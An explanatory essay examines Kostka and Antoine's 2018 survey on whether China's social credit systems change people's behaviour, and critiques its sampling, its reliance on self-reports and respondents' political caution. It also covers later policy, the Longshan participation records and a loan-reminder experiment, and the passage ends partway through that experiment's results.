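# Genia Kostka and Lukas Antoine on how people respond to China's social credit systems

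## China's social credit systems when the study was made

China's social credit systems are a loose group of public and private schemes that record or rate how trustworthy people and organisations are and attach consequences to the result. In "Fostering Model Citizenship" (*Policy & Internet*, 2020), Genia Kostka and Lukas Antoine used a 2018 survey and interviews to find out whether Chinese citizens change their behaviour because of these schemes. Most respondents who knew that a scheme was rating them reported some change. Kostka added in *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* (2020), a piece for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, that more of them had acted to earn a better rating than to escape a penalty.

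Kostka, a professor of Chinese politics at the Freie Universität Berlin, wrote the study of how people behave under the systems with Antoine. Her other work on the subject is mostly about public opinion. In *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019), Kostka examined why so many Chinese people approve of the systems. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), she and colleagues examined how far that approval depends on people not knowing what the systems can do to them.

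### The plan of 2014

Social credit in China began as a narrower idea, a way to assess people's financial records. Fu and Hou, in *Rating Citizens with China's Social Credit System*, trace it to the 1990s and early 2000s, when Chinese officials looked at Western credit-scoring firms such as FICO and Equifax and wanted something similar.

China's social credit project widened in June 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*. The State Council complained that food and drug scandals, commercial swindles, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic misconduct had persisted despite repeated bans, and that people faced little penalty for breaking trust. It wanted more honesty in government, commerce, society at large and the courts. By 2020 it expected to have the basic laws and standards in place, credit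 records covering the whole of society, and a working system for rewarding people who keep trust and punishing those who break it.

A single score for every citizen is not among the plan's main objectives, although foreign journalists compared the social credit systems to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people rate each other's everyday behaviour. The State Council came closest to such a score in a passage about the internet, where it called for assessing users' online conduct and recording a credit grade. For individuals, it mainly asked for records, with full national coverage and particular attention to certain occupations, from civil servants and lawyers to tour guides and vets. Fu and Hou point out that in practice the state has used social credit far more on companies and government bodies than on private citizens.

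The State Council also encouraged localities and departments to run their own trials, and each trial used its own data and rules. Fu and Hou count more than 47 central institutions that keep lists of the trustworthy and untrustworthy, and at least 62 local pilots. In 2015 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, allowed eight companies to develop personal credit ratings, adding commercial systems with their own purposes. By 2018 nobody had combined these systems into a single score. In *What do people in China think about ‘social credit’ monitoring?* (Good Authority, 2019), Kostka found the government pilots fragmented and at an early stage, and thought it unclear whether a national system would follow.

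### Apps, city pilots and lists

In 2018, the scheme most Chinese people knew was Sesame Credit, also called Zhima Credit, which belongs to Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Users join by choice. The company calculates a score from their online behaviour and credit history and shows it to them in a phone app. Kostka compares it to a loyalty scheme. A high score brings cheaper loans, car and bike rentals without a deposit, quicker hotel check-in, and faster visa applications for Luxembourg and Singapore. Tencent, another large Chinese internet company, ran a rival called Tencent Credit.

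Local governments also ran their own pilots. Kostka variously counts 42 localities and "more than 43" cities, while Fu and Hou's later total of 62 includes pilots that only kept lists. Kostka describes the pilots as mandatory, meaning that residents do not sign up. Officials might reward someone who helps the neighbours with a lower tax bill. They might bar someone who evades tax, spreads false information or breaks traffic rules from public-sector jobs or government benefits. The best-known pilot is in Rongcheng, Shandong province, which has given each resident points since 2014. Rongcheng was a showcase, as was Honest Shanghai, an app on which people could check whether a restaurant obeyed food safety rules. In *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, a commentary for the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), Kostka warns that most pilots were less advanced than these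 two examples suggest, and many residents did not know they lived in one.

A blacklist is an official list of people or firms that the authorities penalise for a particular kind of misconduct, and a redlist is a list of those they reward. Neither requires a score. The most famous blacklist predates the 2014 plan. Since July 2013, the Supreme People's Court has published the names of people who defy its judgments. The list is aimed at *laolai*, debtors who could pay but choose not to. Jia Yueting, the founder of the technology company LeEco, has been on it since 2017. Kostka cites press reports that blacklisted people could not buy plane tickets in 2018.

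Local officials had a good deal of freedom to decide what counted as untrustworthy, and some blacklisted people for conduct that had little to do with credit in the ordinary sense. Fu and Hou describe a schoolteacher in Shandong who was blacklisted locally for inflicting corporal punishment on a student, and six people whom Yangzhou blacklisted in 2019 for taking a grievance to Beijing or elsewhere after signing a mediation agreement.

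### One resident, several records

Sesame Credit is a phone app whose owner can see what users buy and whether they repay what they borrow. According to Kostka, buying nappies makes a user look more trustworthy, while buying a lot of online games makes them look less so. Giving to charity helps a user's score, and online ties to people with a reputation for dishonesty harm it. Users cannot tell how much each factor matters because the company keeps its formula secret, but they can see their own scores alongside their friends'. Those with high enough scores can rent a car without paying the deposit that other users pay. Users can also delete the app.

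Changde's scheme covers Ms Lin because she is an adult who lives and works there. Chen and Grossklags (2025) examined its rules in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*. The rules date from 2022, after the survey, but they give exact points. A person gains 20 points for donating to charity and loses 30 for smoking where the city forbids it, so doing each once would leave Ms Lin ten points down. City schemes of this type usually offer benefits such as hospital treatment before payment, cheaper parking and library loans without a deposit, and they often have no stated penalty for a low score.

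If she loses a lawsuit and refuses to pay although she has the money, the Supreme People's Court can put her on its list of defaulters, regardless of her charity points or Sesame score. The court's list is also the record that could stop her from flying.

### Where nudging ends

In behavioural economics, a nudge steers people's choices without forbidding options or greatly changing what they cost. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers, who can still buy cake at the same price. The friends' scores on Ms Lin's phone are a nudge in this sense because they neither reward nor penalise her. Yet Kostka argues in her FES article that such game-like features lead users to compete for a higher score without quite noticing it.

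Most of the other consequences go further than that. A cheap loan or a waived deposit is close to cash, and someone who starts paying bills on time to get one may just be responding to a financial incentive. A ban on public-sector work removes an option outright, as legal penalties have always done. The border is a little vague, since people can disagree about what "greatly" means and the deposit on a shared bicycle is small. The distinction still matters for interpreting the survey, because a respondent who reports better conduct under one of these systems may have responded to a nudge, a payment or a threat, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

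### How the systems stand now

China still has no national score for individuals, and cities still do much of the scoring. Chen and Grossklags searched public documents, platforms and apps between February and May 2024 and identified 56 personal scoring systems, 55 in cities and one for the island province of Hainan. They date the launches to between 2017 and 2022 (Kostka puts the start of Rongcheng's points system earlier), so at least some did not exist when she ran her survey. Most are in the wealthier east, including 12 in Zhejiang province and 10 in Shandong, while western cities usually have none.

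The schemes differ a great deal. Hangzhou's Qianjiang Score has more than five million registered users, whereas the authors could find no clear structure or scoring method in Hohhot, Anqing and Xianning. All four schemes they examined closely disclosed the broad categories used to judge people, but not the weights. Like Kostka, they class participation as compulsory. This is a little puzzling, since Hangzhou has registered users, but a city may count every adult as covered while only those who register benefit.

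Chen and Grossklags also found that the personal schemes rely mainly on rewards. Kostka had made a similar point in 2019 about social credit schemes generally. Individuals can still be penalised through the blacklists, which exist alongside the scores. The evidence for the city schemes consists of published rules, however, and Chen and Grossklags acknowledge that local officials may follow unpublished ones. The city schemes are harsher on companies. In Changde, for example, a firm with the lowest rating cannot apply for government-funded projects.

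National policy since 2020 has mostly tried to give the penalties a legal basis. The Chinese government's *China boosts efforts to deter bad faith* (2020) reports a December 2020 State Council circular that required agencies to follow the law strictly when they record misconduct, put people on lists and punish them. In 2024 the government issued a two-year action plan, *2024—2025 年社会信用体系建设行动计划*, in which it promised to regularly update the national catalogues of the data that agencies may use and the penalties they may impose.

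The main statement of current policy is *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), or "Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System", which the CPC Central Committee and State Council issued in March that year. It lets local governments continue to evaluate individuals as a reference for rewarding the trustworthy, but forbids them to use private information or anything that is not credit information. Whether Ms Lin's cigarette counts as credit information depends on how officials define the term, which the document leaves to other laws and policy papers. Any penalty that reduces a person's rights or adds to their duties must now be based on a law or a formal regulation, not just a policy paper. But the document also extends the blacklists to the property market, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts.

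The leadership has narrowed the grounds for punishment while extending the system to more areas. It does not seem to regard the system as finished. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, conceded in the Chinese government's English summary that the rules were still inconsistent and that agencies shared too little information. *Social Credit System* (2025), from the German news service Table.Media, again found no universal score for every person and company in the new guidelines, and describes them as focused mainly on creditworthiness in business dealings.

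Developments in 2026 fit that reading. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains that new national rules on "credit repair", the procedure by which a company gets a negative record removed, took effect on 1 April. In the same week, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) that the State Council would unify how public bodies evaluate companies, partly to help small firms borrow.

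A national law on social credit, which both the action plan and the 2025 document call for, has taken longer. In January 2026, NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature, still marked the law as not enacted on its page *Social Credit System Development Law*. In May, the Chinese government (2026) published a summary of the year's legislative priorities that mentions road traffic, teachers, childcare and state-owned assets but not social credit, though the summary does not list every bill.

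## What the 2018 survey found

Between February and April 2018, Kostka's team surveyed 2,209 people in China about the country's social credit systems. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) credits Kostka with the first published survey on the topic. Kostka reported the findings on public opinion in her 2019 article, and she and Antoine used the survey again for "Fostering Model Citizenship". The results on behaviour given here come from that article's abstract and Kostka's summaries of the research.

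### Who answered

People took part online, through apps, mobile websites and desktop computers. According to Freie Universität Berlin's press release *More than two thirds of Chinese take a positive view* (2018), the team recruited them by "river sampling", which means inviting whoever happens to be online instead of drawing names from a list. The team invited more than 350,000 people, and fewer than one in 150 ended up in the sample. That is not quite a response rate, because survey firms often turn volunteers away once they have enough people of a given age or region. Still, those who answered could differ considerably from those who did not.

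The sample matched China's internet users aged 14 to 65 by age, gender and region. This matching could not prevent a surplus of people who are comfortable with apps, who are probably more likely than most to have a Sesame score. The sample also seems to have been heavily urban. Approval of social credit was 82% in urban areas and 68% in rural ones, so an overall rate of about 80% means that roughly six in seven respondents lived in urban areas.

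There is also some doubt about who China's internet users are, which a researcher has to know to match a sample to them. In *Surveying Internet Users in China*, Stockmann and Luo describe a long-standing debate over how to treat official Chinese data. They checked the official internet statistics against a 2018 survey that was, to their knowledge, the first nationally representative one on internet use.

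Kostka's team also interviewed people. She mentions 15 semi-structured interviews in her MERICS commentary and "dozens" of in-depth interviews in her 2019 article for Good Authority, so the team may have kept interviewing after the first results came out.

### Many people, few kinds of conduct

Kostka and Antoine report that a high share of respondents had changed their behavior at least once because of a social credit system. In her FES article, Kostka writes that nearly all of those who knew they were in a government pilot had changed their behavior in at least one way. The response was weaker among users of commercial systems, though a majority still reported some change. She gives no percentage for either group.

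People in the government pilots reported volunteering or donating money more often, while users of Sesame Credit and similar apps reported changing how they shopped and paid. In her Good Authority article, Kostka writes that people reported changes in only a few areas, such as mobile payment, online shopping and obeying traffic rules.

In the FES article, Kostka also reports that 17% of respondents had unfriended someone on social media in response to the scoring, and almost one in five had posted differently to protect their score. These are the most troubling results in the survey because they concern friendship and speech, and dropping an acquaintance for the sake of a score does not make someone more honest in any ordinary sense.

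It is unclear how many people the two figures represent, because Kostka does not state in the article whether the 17% is a share of all respondents (about 375 people) or only of those using a commercial system (about 300). The figure on posting has the same ambiguity. Freie Universität Berlin's press release gives a single figure of 18% for people who changed their posting and removed contacts, also without a clear base.

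The press release also lists, as evidence that the systems already influence behaviour, that 72% of respondents let a company's social credit assessment affect what they bought. But a shopper who avoids a badly rated restaurant is using someone else's rating, much as people use online reviews, and need not have changed anything to improve their own. The 72% figure is therefore not evidence of whether being rated changes how people behave. Neither is Kostka's finding that more than half of respondents had changed their attitudes to privacy when using a commercial system, because it concerns attitudes rather than behaviour.

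In March 2019 Kostka wrote in Good Authority that the schemes had "very limited reach", because people had changed their behaviour in only a few categories. The 2020 article instead stresses how many people had changed. Both descriptions can be correct, because many people can each change only a few kinds of behaviour.

A made-up example shows how far apart the two counts can be. Suppose a questionnaire lists ten kinds of conduct, and each respondent has a one-in-ten chance of reporting a change in each, independently of the others. The chance of reporting no change at all is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so about 65% of respondents report at least one change, even though the average respondent reports only one. The changes Kostka's respondents reported were less scattered, clustering in shopping, payment and traffic, but it is still true that the more kinds of conduct a researcher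 asks about, the easier it is for a respondent to report at least one change. Someone who once waited at a red light with the score in mind would count, as would someone who had reorganised their finances.

### Who knew about the pilots

More than 80% of respondents said they used a commercial system, most often Sesame Credit. Only 7%, about 155 people, said they were part of a government pilot. But when Kostka checked where respondents lived, 43%, about 950 people, were in a place with a government pilot. She reports in her MERICS commentary that just 11% of these residents, about 104 people, knew they were part of one.

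If 155 people said they were in a pilot and only 104 of them lived where Kostka had located one, then about 50 believed they were in a pilot somewhere else. Some may have kept ties to a city they had moved away from, or mistaken a court blacklist or a commercial app for a government scheme. Kostka's list may also have been incomplete. A sizeable part of the group that reported the strongest response may not have been in a pilot at all.

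The finding that "nearly all" participants in government pilots changed their behaviour is based on 155 people. If "nearly all" means 95%, or about 147 people, a random sample of that size from everyone living under a pilot would be accurate to within about four percentage points. The bigger problem is that these 155 were the people who had noticed they were in a pilot. About 850 respondents lived in pilot areas without knowing they were part of one, and they could hardly have changed their behaviour in response to it. Even if all 104 aware residents had changed something, they would make up only 11% of the respondents who lived in pilot areas.

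People who notice a pilot probably differ from their neighbours in other ways. They may follow the news more closely, work for the government or have applied for one of the rewards. Good conduct may even lead to awareness. A retired teacher who has volunteered for years might first hear about the points from her volunteer organiser. She would then count as an aware participant who volunteers a lot, although the scheme had not caused her to volunteer.

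Many of the people who said in 2018 that no government pilot was rating them may have been right. Kostka told Chang (2019), in an interview in *Getting Ahead*, that most pilot cities were focusing on businesses and only a few on individuals. Freie Universität Berlin (2023) later reported that of 62 pilots she studied, only half were developed enough by 2022 to track individuals as well as companies. In her FES article, Kostka concluded that much of the population knew little about the subject. But the low awareness may reflect how little the pilots did to ordinary residents more than public ignorance, which would fit her phrase about limited reach.

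Low awareness persisted, though. In *Accepting but not engaging with it*, a later study based on 44 interviews, Li and Kostka list it among the reasons most interviewees took no active part in local government systems.

Selection also makes it hard to compare government and commercial systems. Nearly all of the government group reported changing their behaviour, compared with a majority of the commercial group. But the government group was the 7% of respondents who had noticed an obscure scheme, while the commercial group was more than four-fifths of the sample and included people who had joined and then forgotten about it. Quite a few respondents did not know their own Sesame score, according to Kostka's Good Authority article. It would be fairer to compare the government group with the most attentive tenth of Sesame users, nearly all of whom might also have reported a change. The two groups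 probably overlap heavily, since most people who knew about a government pilot are likely to have had a commercial score. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that government systems changed behaviour more effectively than commercial ones, though it doesn't rule that out.

### What people can report about themselves

Kostka writes in the FES article that it is "beyond dispute" that people change their behaviour when they know a system will score it. Her survey does not support so strong a claim, because it contains only self-reported change and has no comparison group of similar people whom nobody rated. Paying by phone was spreading quickly in China in 2018 anyway, including among many people who never thought about their score. To measure what the systems added, a researcher would need to know how the same people would have behaved without them, which later experiments and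 loan records come closer to showing.

The survey left that comparison to the respondents. Anyone who says that a score changed their behaviour has to remember what they used to do, guess what they would be doing now without the score, and attribute the difference to it. People are bad at this, and Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, tested how well Americans could say whether a piece of information had changed their political views. In one example, participants read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him. But when Graham and Coppock ran an experiment that showed the accusation only to randomly chosen participants, it made almost no difference to Democrats' support, presumably because few of them would have supported Cornish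 anyway. Among Republicans, most of whom had said the accusation had no effect on them, support fell by two points on a seven-point scale.

In 12 of 20 such comparisons, people's own reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment. The paper's later *Errata* did not change that count. Graham and Coppock attribute much of the error to people answering an easier question than the one asked. When asked whether a scandal changed their opinion, people say what their opinion is. When participants could state their opinion first, the share reporting any change fell by ten percentage points.

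Respondents to Kostka's survey could have made a similar slip. A woman who has always paid her bills on time might say yes when asked whether her Sesame score affects how she pays, because she wants it known that she pays on time. Graham and Coppock also cite studies showing that people tend to exaggerate how much their personality has improved over the years, which would inflate reports of becoming a more careful driver or a more generous donor.

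The parallel is limited because Graham and Coppock studied attitudes, and an act such as deleting a contact is easier to remember than a past opinion. The 17% who said they had unfriended someone probably did, although they might have had several reasons. The share who reported a change could be too low, since people often forget that they ever behaved differently, and some of Kostka's respondents may have changed without noticing. But it is more likely to be too high, because one doubtful yes is enough for a respondent to be counted.

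### Caution in an authoritarian state

Respondents may also have misreported on purpose. In Kostka's best-known result, 80% of respondents approved of social credit systems, and about half of the whole sample approved strongly. Another 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Only 1% thought China should not have a national system. Few policies anywhere are that popular, and Kostka acknowledges in her MERICS commentary that the authoritarian setting may explain part of the approval rate.

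Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, measured this kind of caution in an online survey of 1,602 Chinese adults that ran from April 2018, the month Kostka's ended, to June. They used a list experiment, which lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual answers. One randomly chosen group saw a list of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police, and said only how many of the four they trusted. Another group saw the same list with the central government added. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who trust the central government.

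By this method, 76.7% trusted it. When Nicholson and Huang asked directly, 90.4% said they did, so direct questioning overstated trust by 13.7 percentage points. The gap was 5.3 points for local government and 22.6 points for the abolition of the presidential term limit that March. Earlier list experiments on trust in China's central government or leaders had found gaps of 4 to 28 points, so the size of the overstatement is uncertain.

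If Kostka's respondents overstated their approval of social credit by as much as people overstated their trust in the central government, true approval would be about 66%. Using the larger gap found for removing the term limit, it would be about 57%. Both corrections are fairly crude, since they come from other questions and nobody knows how sensitive social credit felt in early 2018, but both leave a majority in favour. There is more reason to doubt the neutral answers, which 19% of respondents gave. Kostka suspected that this group included doubters, and Nicholson and Huang found that most people who gave a neutral answer about removing the term limit did not support it when they could answer indirectly.

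Caution may also have distorted the differences between groups. Kostka found the strongest approval among older, richer, better-educated and urban people. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, people with high incomes overstated their trust in government, while those with low incomes did not. Some of the approval Kostka found among richer people may therefore reflect caution.

However, a note in *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) refers to experiments in which Chinese citizens did not give more politically correct answers after hearing that a survey had ties to the Communist Party. If fear shaped most answers, hearing this should have made some difference, unless people already assumed that the Party could read everything.

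It is less clear how respondents' caution would affect the results on behaviour. People risk little by admitting that they changed how they pay for groceries. Respondents in a government pilot might have claimed to volunteer more because that is what the government wants to hear, which would exaggerate the effect. But people who admit that a score changed what they post also admit that they had something else to say. Cautious respondents would tend not to disclose that, so the share who had censored themselves could be higher than one in five.

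Kostka wrote in Good Authority that the interviews matched the survey, which gave her team confidence that respondents were not falsifying their answers for fear of reprisals. The interviewees did criticise the systems as well as praise them. Some complained that the scoring was unfair and doubted that it would apply equally to powerful people, and one pointed out how hard it is to repair a low score after a long illness. This gives Kostka's argument some force, because people too frightened to criticise would probably have kept quiet about the powerful.

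Still, an interview is less anonymous than a survey taken on a phone, so someone who was careful in the survey had at least as much reason to be careful in an interview. Kostka also uses the interviews mainly to defend the approval figures. They help less with the reports of changed behaviour, since a person who misjudges why they started paying on time will probably give an interviewer the same mistaken explanation.

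## Why people respond, and why many do not

Kostka and Antoine argue that people who reported changing their behaviour did so mainly for the material benefits of a higher score, such as a waived deposit, or for social recognition, such as standing well with friends and neighbours. In their account, fewer people acted because they feared a penalty. This ranking of motives is less certain than it seems, because hardly any respondents had a penalty to fear in 2018.

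### Scores that friends can see

In her FES article, Kostka likens Sesame Credit to a computer game because the app tracks progress in each category the company assesses and shows friends' scores. She thinks this partly explains why so many people signed up, since people don't want to miss a game their friends are playing.

That explains why people join better than it explains how they behave. Someone may install the app because a girlfriend has it and then forget about it, and a ranking can't motivate people who never look at it.

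Some evidence suggests that people with low scores would lose respect. In a separate online survey of 2,028 people, 62% said they would look at a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy. But the friend was hypothetical, and people may judge others by their scores without trying to raise their own.

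Some villages seek the same effect with noticeboards. The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* describes Jiakuang Majia, a village in Rongcheng that puts red stars and flags beside residents' names on public boards. Yang Qiuyun, a villager, walks around every day with pen and paper, noting what her neighbours do for the community. According to the article, she gave two points to someone who spent eight hours installing a basketball hoop, 30 to someone who donated a television worth 3,000 yuan (about $445), and 10 each to two people with a son in the army in Tibet.

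A day's work earned only two points, so the neighbours' regard probably mattered more than the points, and the hoop may have mattered more than either. The points given to a soldier's parents don't reward any new conduct. Fifteen minutes' drive away, in the centre of Rongcheng, few people on the street had heard of the system or their own score, although the government had promoted the system for seven years. A star on a board brings much more recognition in a village, where everyone knows the names, than in a city.

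The evidence on material benefits is also mixed. In Good Authority in 2019, Kostka wrote that many users did not know their Sesame score, and she took this as a sign that the perks were "not particularly important" to them. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation that people change their conduct to earn those perks. Both could be true if a fairly small group pursues the benefits while a larger one ignores them, but then the benefits explain only the small group's conduct.

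### Few penalties to fear

Kostka concludes in the FES article that positive incentives evidently affect behaviour more strongly than the fear of negative consequences. She bases this on the number of respondents who gave each motive.

A count of this kind depends on how many people face each incentive. Suppose that 80% of people can earn rewards, which change the behavior of a quarter of them, and that 7% face penalties, which change the behavior of 90% of them. Then 20% of the sample would report acting for a reward and about 6% would report acting from fear, even though penalties would be far more effective on the people who faced them. These numbers are invented, but 80% is close to the share of Kostka's respondents who used a commercial system, and 7% is close to the share who knew of a government pilot.

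The commercial systems gave people little to fear. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and technology, explains in MERICS's *The social credit system* that Sesame Credit does not punish users with low scores. They just don't get the better rewards, much as an airline passenger without a gold card does not get its privileges. Respondents could have feared the court blacklist even if they belonged to no pilot, but most people do not defy court judgments, so they had no behavior to change.

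Some city schemes followed the same pattern. A researcher writing for the think tank Digital Asia Hub visited Fuzhou and Xiamen, two cities on the south-east coast, in spring 2019. Fuzhou had listed nearly 50 offences, all already illegal, for which residents would lose 5 to 150 points. A low score itself carried no penalty, and officials said they had no plans to add one because they lacked the legal backing. Someone who broke a traffic law would pay the same fine as before and might also lose a discount.

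Penalties were much more prominent in a north-eastern city that Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas call Meritown. SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises their study of the city's 2019 rules. Of the 389 scoring rules, 124 reward conduct and 265 punish it. Residents with the top rating get a discount on heating, while those with the lowest face police monitoring. A survey there might produce a different balance of motives from the one Kostka found across the country.

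Meritown also shows how hard it can be to tell a reward from a penalty. Public servants there must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 they have been able to earn them only by volunteering. A clerk who spends a Saturday picking up litter could truthfully tell a researcher that the aim was to raise a score, but the underlying motive may be fear of a stalled career. Whether a stalled career is a missed reward or a punishment depends on whether one sees promotion as a normal part of the job, so two respondents in the same position might answer differently.

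### What the state media left out

People can only fear penalties they have heard of. For their 2022 article on information control, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao ran an experiment in 2019 with 750 elite students at three universities in eastern, northern and western China. They randomly divided the students into four groups. One group read about the use of social credit to keep order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about its use for repression, for example to punish someone who had criticised the government. A third read about both uses, and a control group read about neither.

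Students' average support for social credit systems was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 of a point, while reading about public order did not raise it. The drop was larger among students who got their information only from state media. The researchers attribute this to the greater shock of hearing something new. Students who learned about repression were still, on average, more in favour than against.

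The researchers also read 646 reports on social credit from China's three most important state media outlets. Only 2.8%, or about 18 reports, were negative, and just one sentence in those 18 touched on possible political repression. Yet at least ten local governments had schemes with rules for punishing petitioners and protesters. In Meritown, two-thirds of the political offences concern petitioning the local government, even though petitioning is legal.

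A later experiment qualifies the result. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China’s social credit system*, gave 1,600 people in China either a Western or a Chinese description of the system. The Western description lowered support only when the researchers also told people that the system monitored social behaviour.

This evidence concerns support, and the idea that people who know more about the penalties would also behave differently is an inference, not a finding of either experiment. The direction of any change is also unclear. A student who learns that criticism can lower a score might post more carefully, which would make the system more effective at changing conduct, or might delete an optional app, which would remove its influence. The research suggests that Kostka's respondents in 2018 had little chance to learn about the harsher uses, so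 the small role of fear in their answers may reflect what they had been told rather than how people react to threats.

### Who the rewards suit

Kostka's explanation also implies that the systems will influence some groups more than others, because a reward only works on people who want it. Faster hotel check-in, for example, is useful to someone who travels for work but not to a farmer who never stays in hotels. Kostka argues in the FES article that cities, where better-off people tend to live, offer the widest range of benefits. She uses this to explain why richer, better-educated urban respondents approved of the systems most.

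By contrast, Stockmann and Luo (2025), in *The Digital Dilemma*, were surprised to find that people in less developed provinces used commercial ratings more. They also found that financial motives outweighed worries about privacy. They argue that the ratings helped people get round unequal access to loans from traditional banks. Where Alibaba's financial services were well established, people were almost certain to be supplying data to a rating platform.

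The two accounts are partly compatible because Kostka was explaining approval and Stockmann and Luo were explaining use. A well-paid manager may like the idea of social credit more than a migrant worker does and still need it less. But where the accounts conflict, Stockmann and Luo have the better data on who takes part. Their interviewers met respondents face to face in 2018, got answers from 67.1% of those they approached, and chose locations by satellite positioning so that the sample would include migrant workers, whom most Chinese surveys miss. Their findings are consistent with the claim that incentives appeal unevenly, but not with the idea that they appeal mainly to the urban well-off, at least for credit.

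In government schemes, the rules themselves can cause the unevenness. Rural residents of Meritown get 6% of the reward opportunities and 28% of the penalties, compared with 48% and 12% for urban residents. Government staff have more ways to earn points than anyone else, but also face closer scrutiny. Ordinary residents mostly depend on small rewards, such as two points for ten hours of volunteering.

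### Accepting a system without using it

Li and Kostka asked why people who approve of a local government system so often ignore it. In 44 semi-structured interviews, they worked from a list of topics but could follow up on what people told them. Most interviewees viewed social credit positively but took no active part in their local scheme.

Li and Kostka report several reasons for not joining besides not having heard of the scheme. People thought that registering and keeping up a decent score would take a lot of effort, and they found the benefits unappealing. They also worried about the privacy and safety of their data, the accuracy and fairness of the algorithm, and other risks of joining. Participation was voluntary, so they could stay out.

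Some of these reasons involve distrust, but others are ordinary. Someone may strongly approve of a scheme but not join because uploading documents is too much trouble to save a few yuan on parking. Kostka's 80% approval rate is therefore a poor guide to how many people a local scheme can influence. Li and Kostka could establish from 44 interviews that people have these reasons, but not how common each one is.

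According to Digital Asia Hub, officials counted 1.7 million registered users in Fuzhou, roughly 21% of the population, about a year after the launch. Of these, 64% had used their score for a benefit at least once, or about 13% of the city. Xiamen had 210,059 users, about 5% of its population, and 53% of them had claimed a benefit, or fewer than 3% of residents. Around half of those claimants had used the score to borrow library books without a deposit.

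Even registration overstates how engaged people were. Several Fuzhou residents told the visitors that they had a score only because they used the city's app to ride the subway. They knew very little about it, although a score of 686 or more would have cut the fare for every journey by 20%.

The voluntary sign-up seems to contradict Kostka's earlier description of the government pilots as mandatory. This is partly because cities differ. Meritown gives every adult a score tied to their national identity number, whereas residents of Fuzhou and Xiamen had to sign up to get one. It may also be because a city's score can cover residents who never register, as Hangzhou's does.

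The word "mandatory" is misleading for cities where most people could ignore the score without penalty, if it suggests a population under constant pressure to behave well. The survey's government group is also harder to interpret, because some of the 7% who said they belonged to a pilot may have signed up for it. People who sign up for a scheme that rewards volunteering probably include many who already volunteer or want to. The group's high rate of reported change would then partly reflect who signed up, in addition to the selection that comes from having noticed the pilot.

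### The Longshan records

*Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, examines the personal scoring scheme of Longshan, in northern China. It draws on 2,362,201 participation records from 2019 to 2023, about 470,000 a year, which show what people did rather than what they remembered doing. The researchers also conducted 135 interviews and observed the scheme for ten months between 2023 and 2025.

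Residents of Longshan can earn points through a community channel, where scores are low, or a city channel, where they are high. The two channels differ mainly in volunteer hours. The researchers used cluster analysis to sort participants into five groups with similar patterns of activity. A small group with plenty of resources took part often and in several ways, and earned the most points, mainly through the city channel. Most residents took part occasionally through the community channel, and their scores stayed low.

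The most active and highest-scoring people were the *dama*, a colloquial term for middle-aged and older women. They had free time and close ties to the people who ran the scheme, who applied the rules on hours and access flexibly. Middle-aged Party members who still worked came second, with status and connections but less time. Freelance or retired sanitation and maintenance workers had plenty of time and took part repeatedly, but their scores stayed near zero, mainly because they lacked those connections.

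A survey like Kostka's could not have revealed this. Records distinguish someone who volunteered once from someone who volunteers every week, and they don't depend on anyone's memory or candour. The Longshan study also shows a weakness in using scores to measure good conduct. The sanitation workers kept turning up for almost no reward, which suggests that points were not their main reason for doing so. Judged by points alone, they would seem to have ignored the scheme.

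The records still cannot show that the score caused anyone to volunteer. The *dama* had the time and contacts to volunteer easily, with or without points, and some may have been doing the same work for years before anyone recorded it. If so, the scheme changed how the city counted their work without increasing the amount they did. Only figures from before the scheme, or from a city without one, could show whether it led people to volunteer more.

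Officials may also have their own reasons for producing records. In *Metricocracy*, a talk at Harvard University based on fieldwork inside a social credit bureaucracy, Liu (2025) described selective data collection and "widespread fabrication". According to Liu, local officials and residents kept up a performance of the system that both privately thought futile, and the system survived largely because it helped officials' careers. Nothing in the Longshan paper's summary indicates that its records are invented, and the researchers had ten months of observation in which to notice if they were. But where an official's promotion depends on volunteer activity, a rise in recorded volunteer hours may partly reflect the official's effort.

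## What experiments and loan records show

In *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, Liao, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe two experiments on Quant Group, a Chinese platform that arranges small loans without collateral. In April 2017 the platform added a warning to the text messages it sent to some borrowers but not others. Who got the warning was largely random, and the platform recorded who repaid, so the result does not depend on borrowers' own reports of how they changed.

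### A warning by text message

Quant Group's typical applicant was a man in his late twenties, and the average loan in the first experiment was about 3,000 yuan for three months, at 6.8% interest a month. Half of the platform's lenders had to report to the central bank's credit registry whether borrowers repaid. The other half could not, but their contracts used much the same wording, and a new borrower would have struggled to tell which kind of lender he had. The researchers used only loans from one lender that reported, so everyone in the experiments faced the same consequences, and the warning changed only what borrowers knew about those consequences.

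The first experiment covered 1,464 new borrowers who had already taken out their loans. All got a text message confirming the transfer, and for 332 of them the message added that their repayment or default would be reported to the registry immediately. Two months after the due date, 11.4% of the unwarned borrowers had not repaid, compared with 5.1% of the warned ones. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Liao and colleagues estimated the effect at 7 percentage points. The estimate is fairly imprecise because only about 17 of the warned borrowers defaulted. The unadjusted gap of 6.3 points has a margin of error of about three points.

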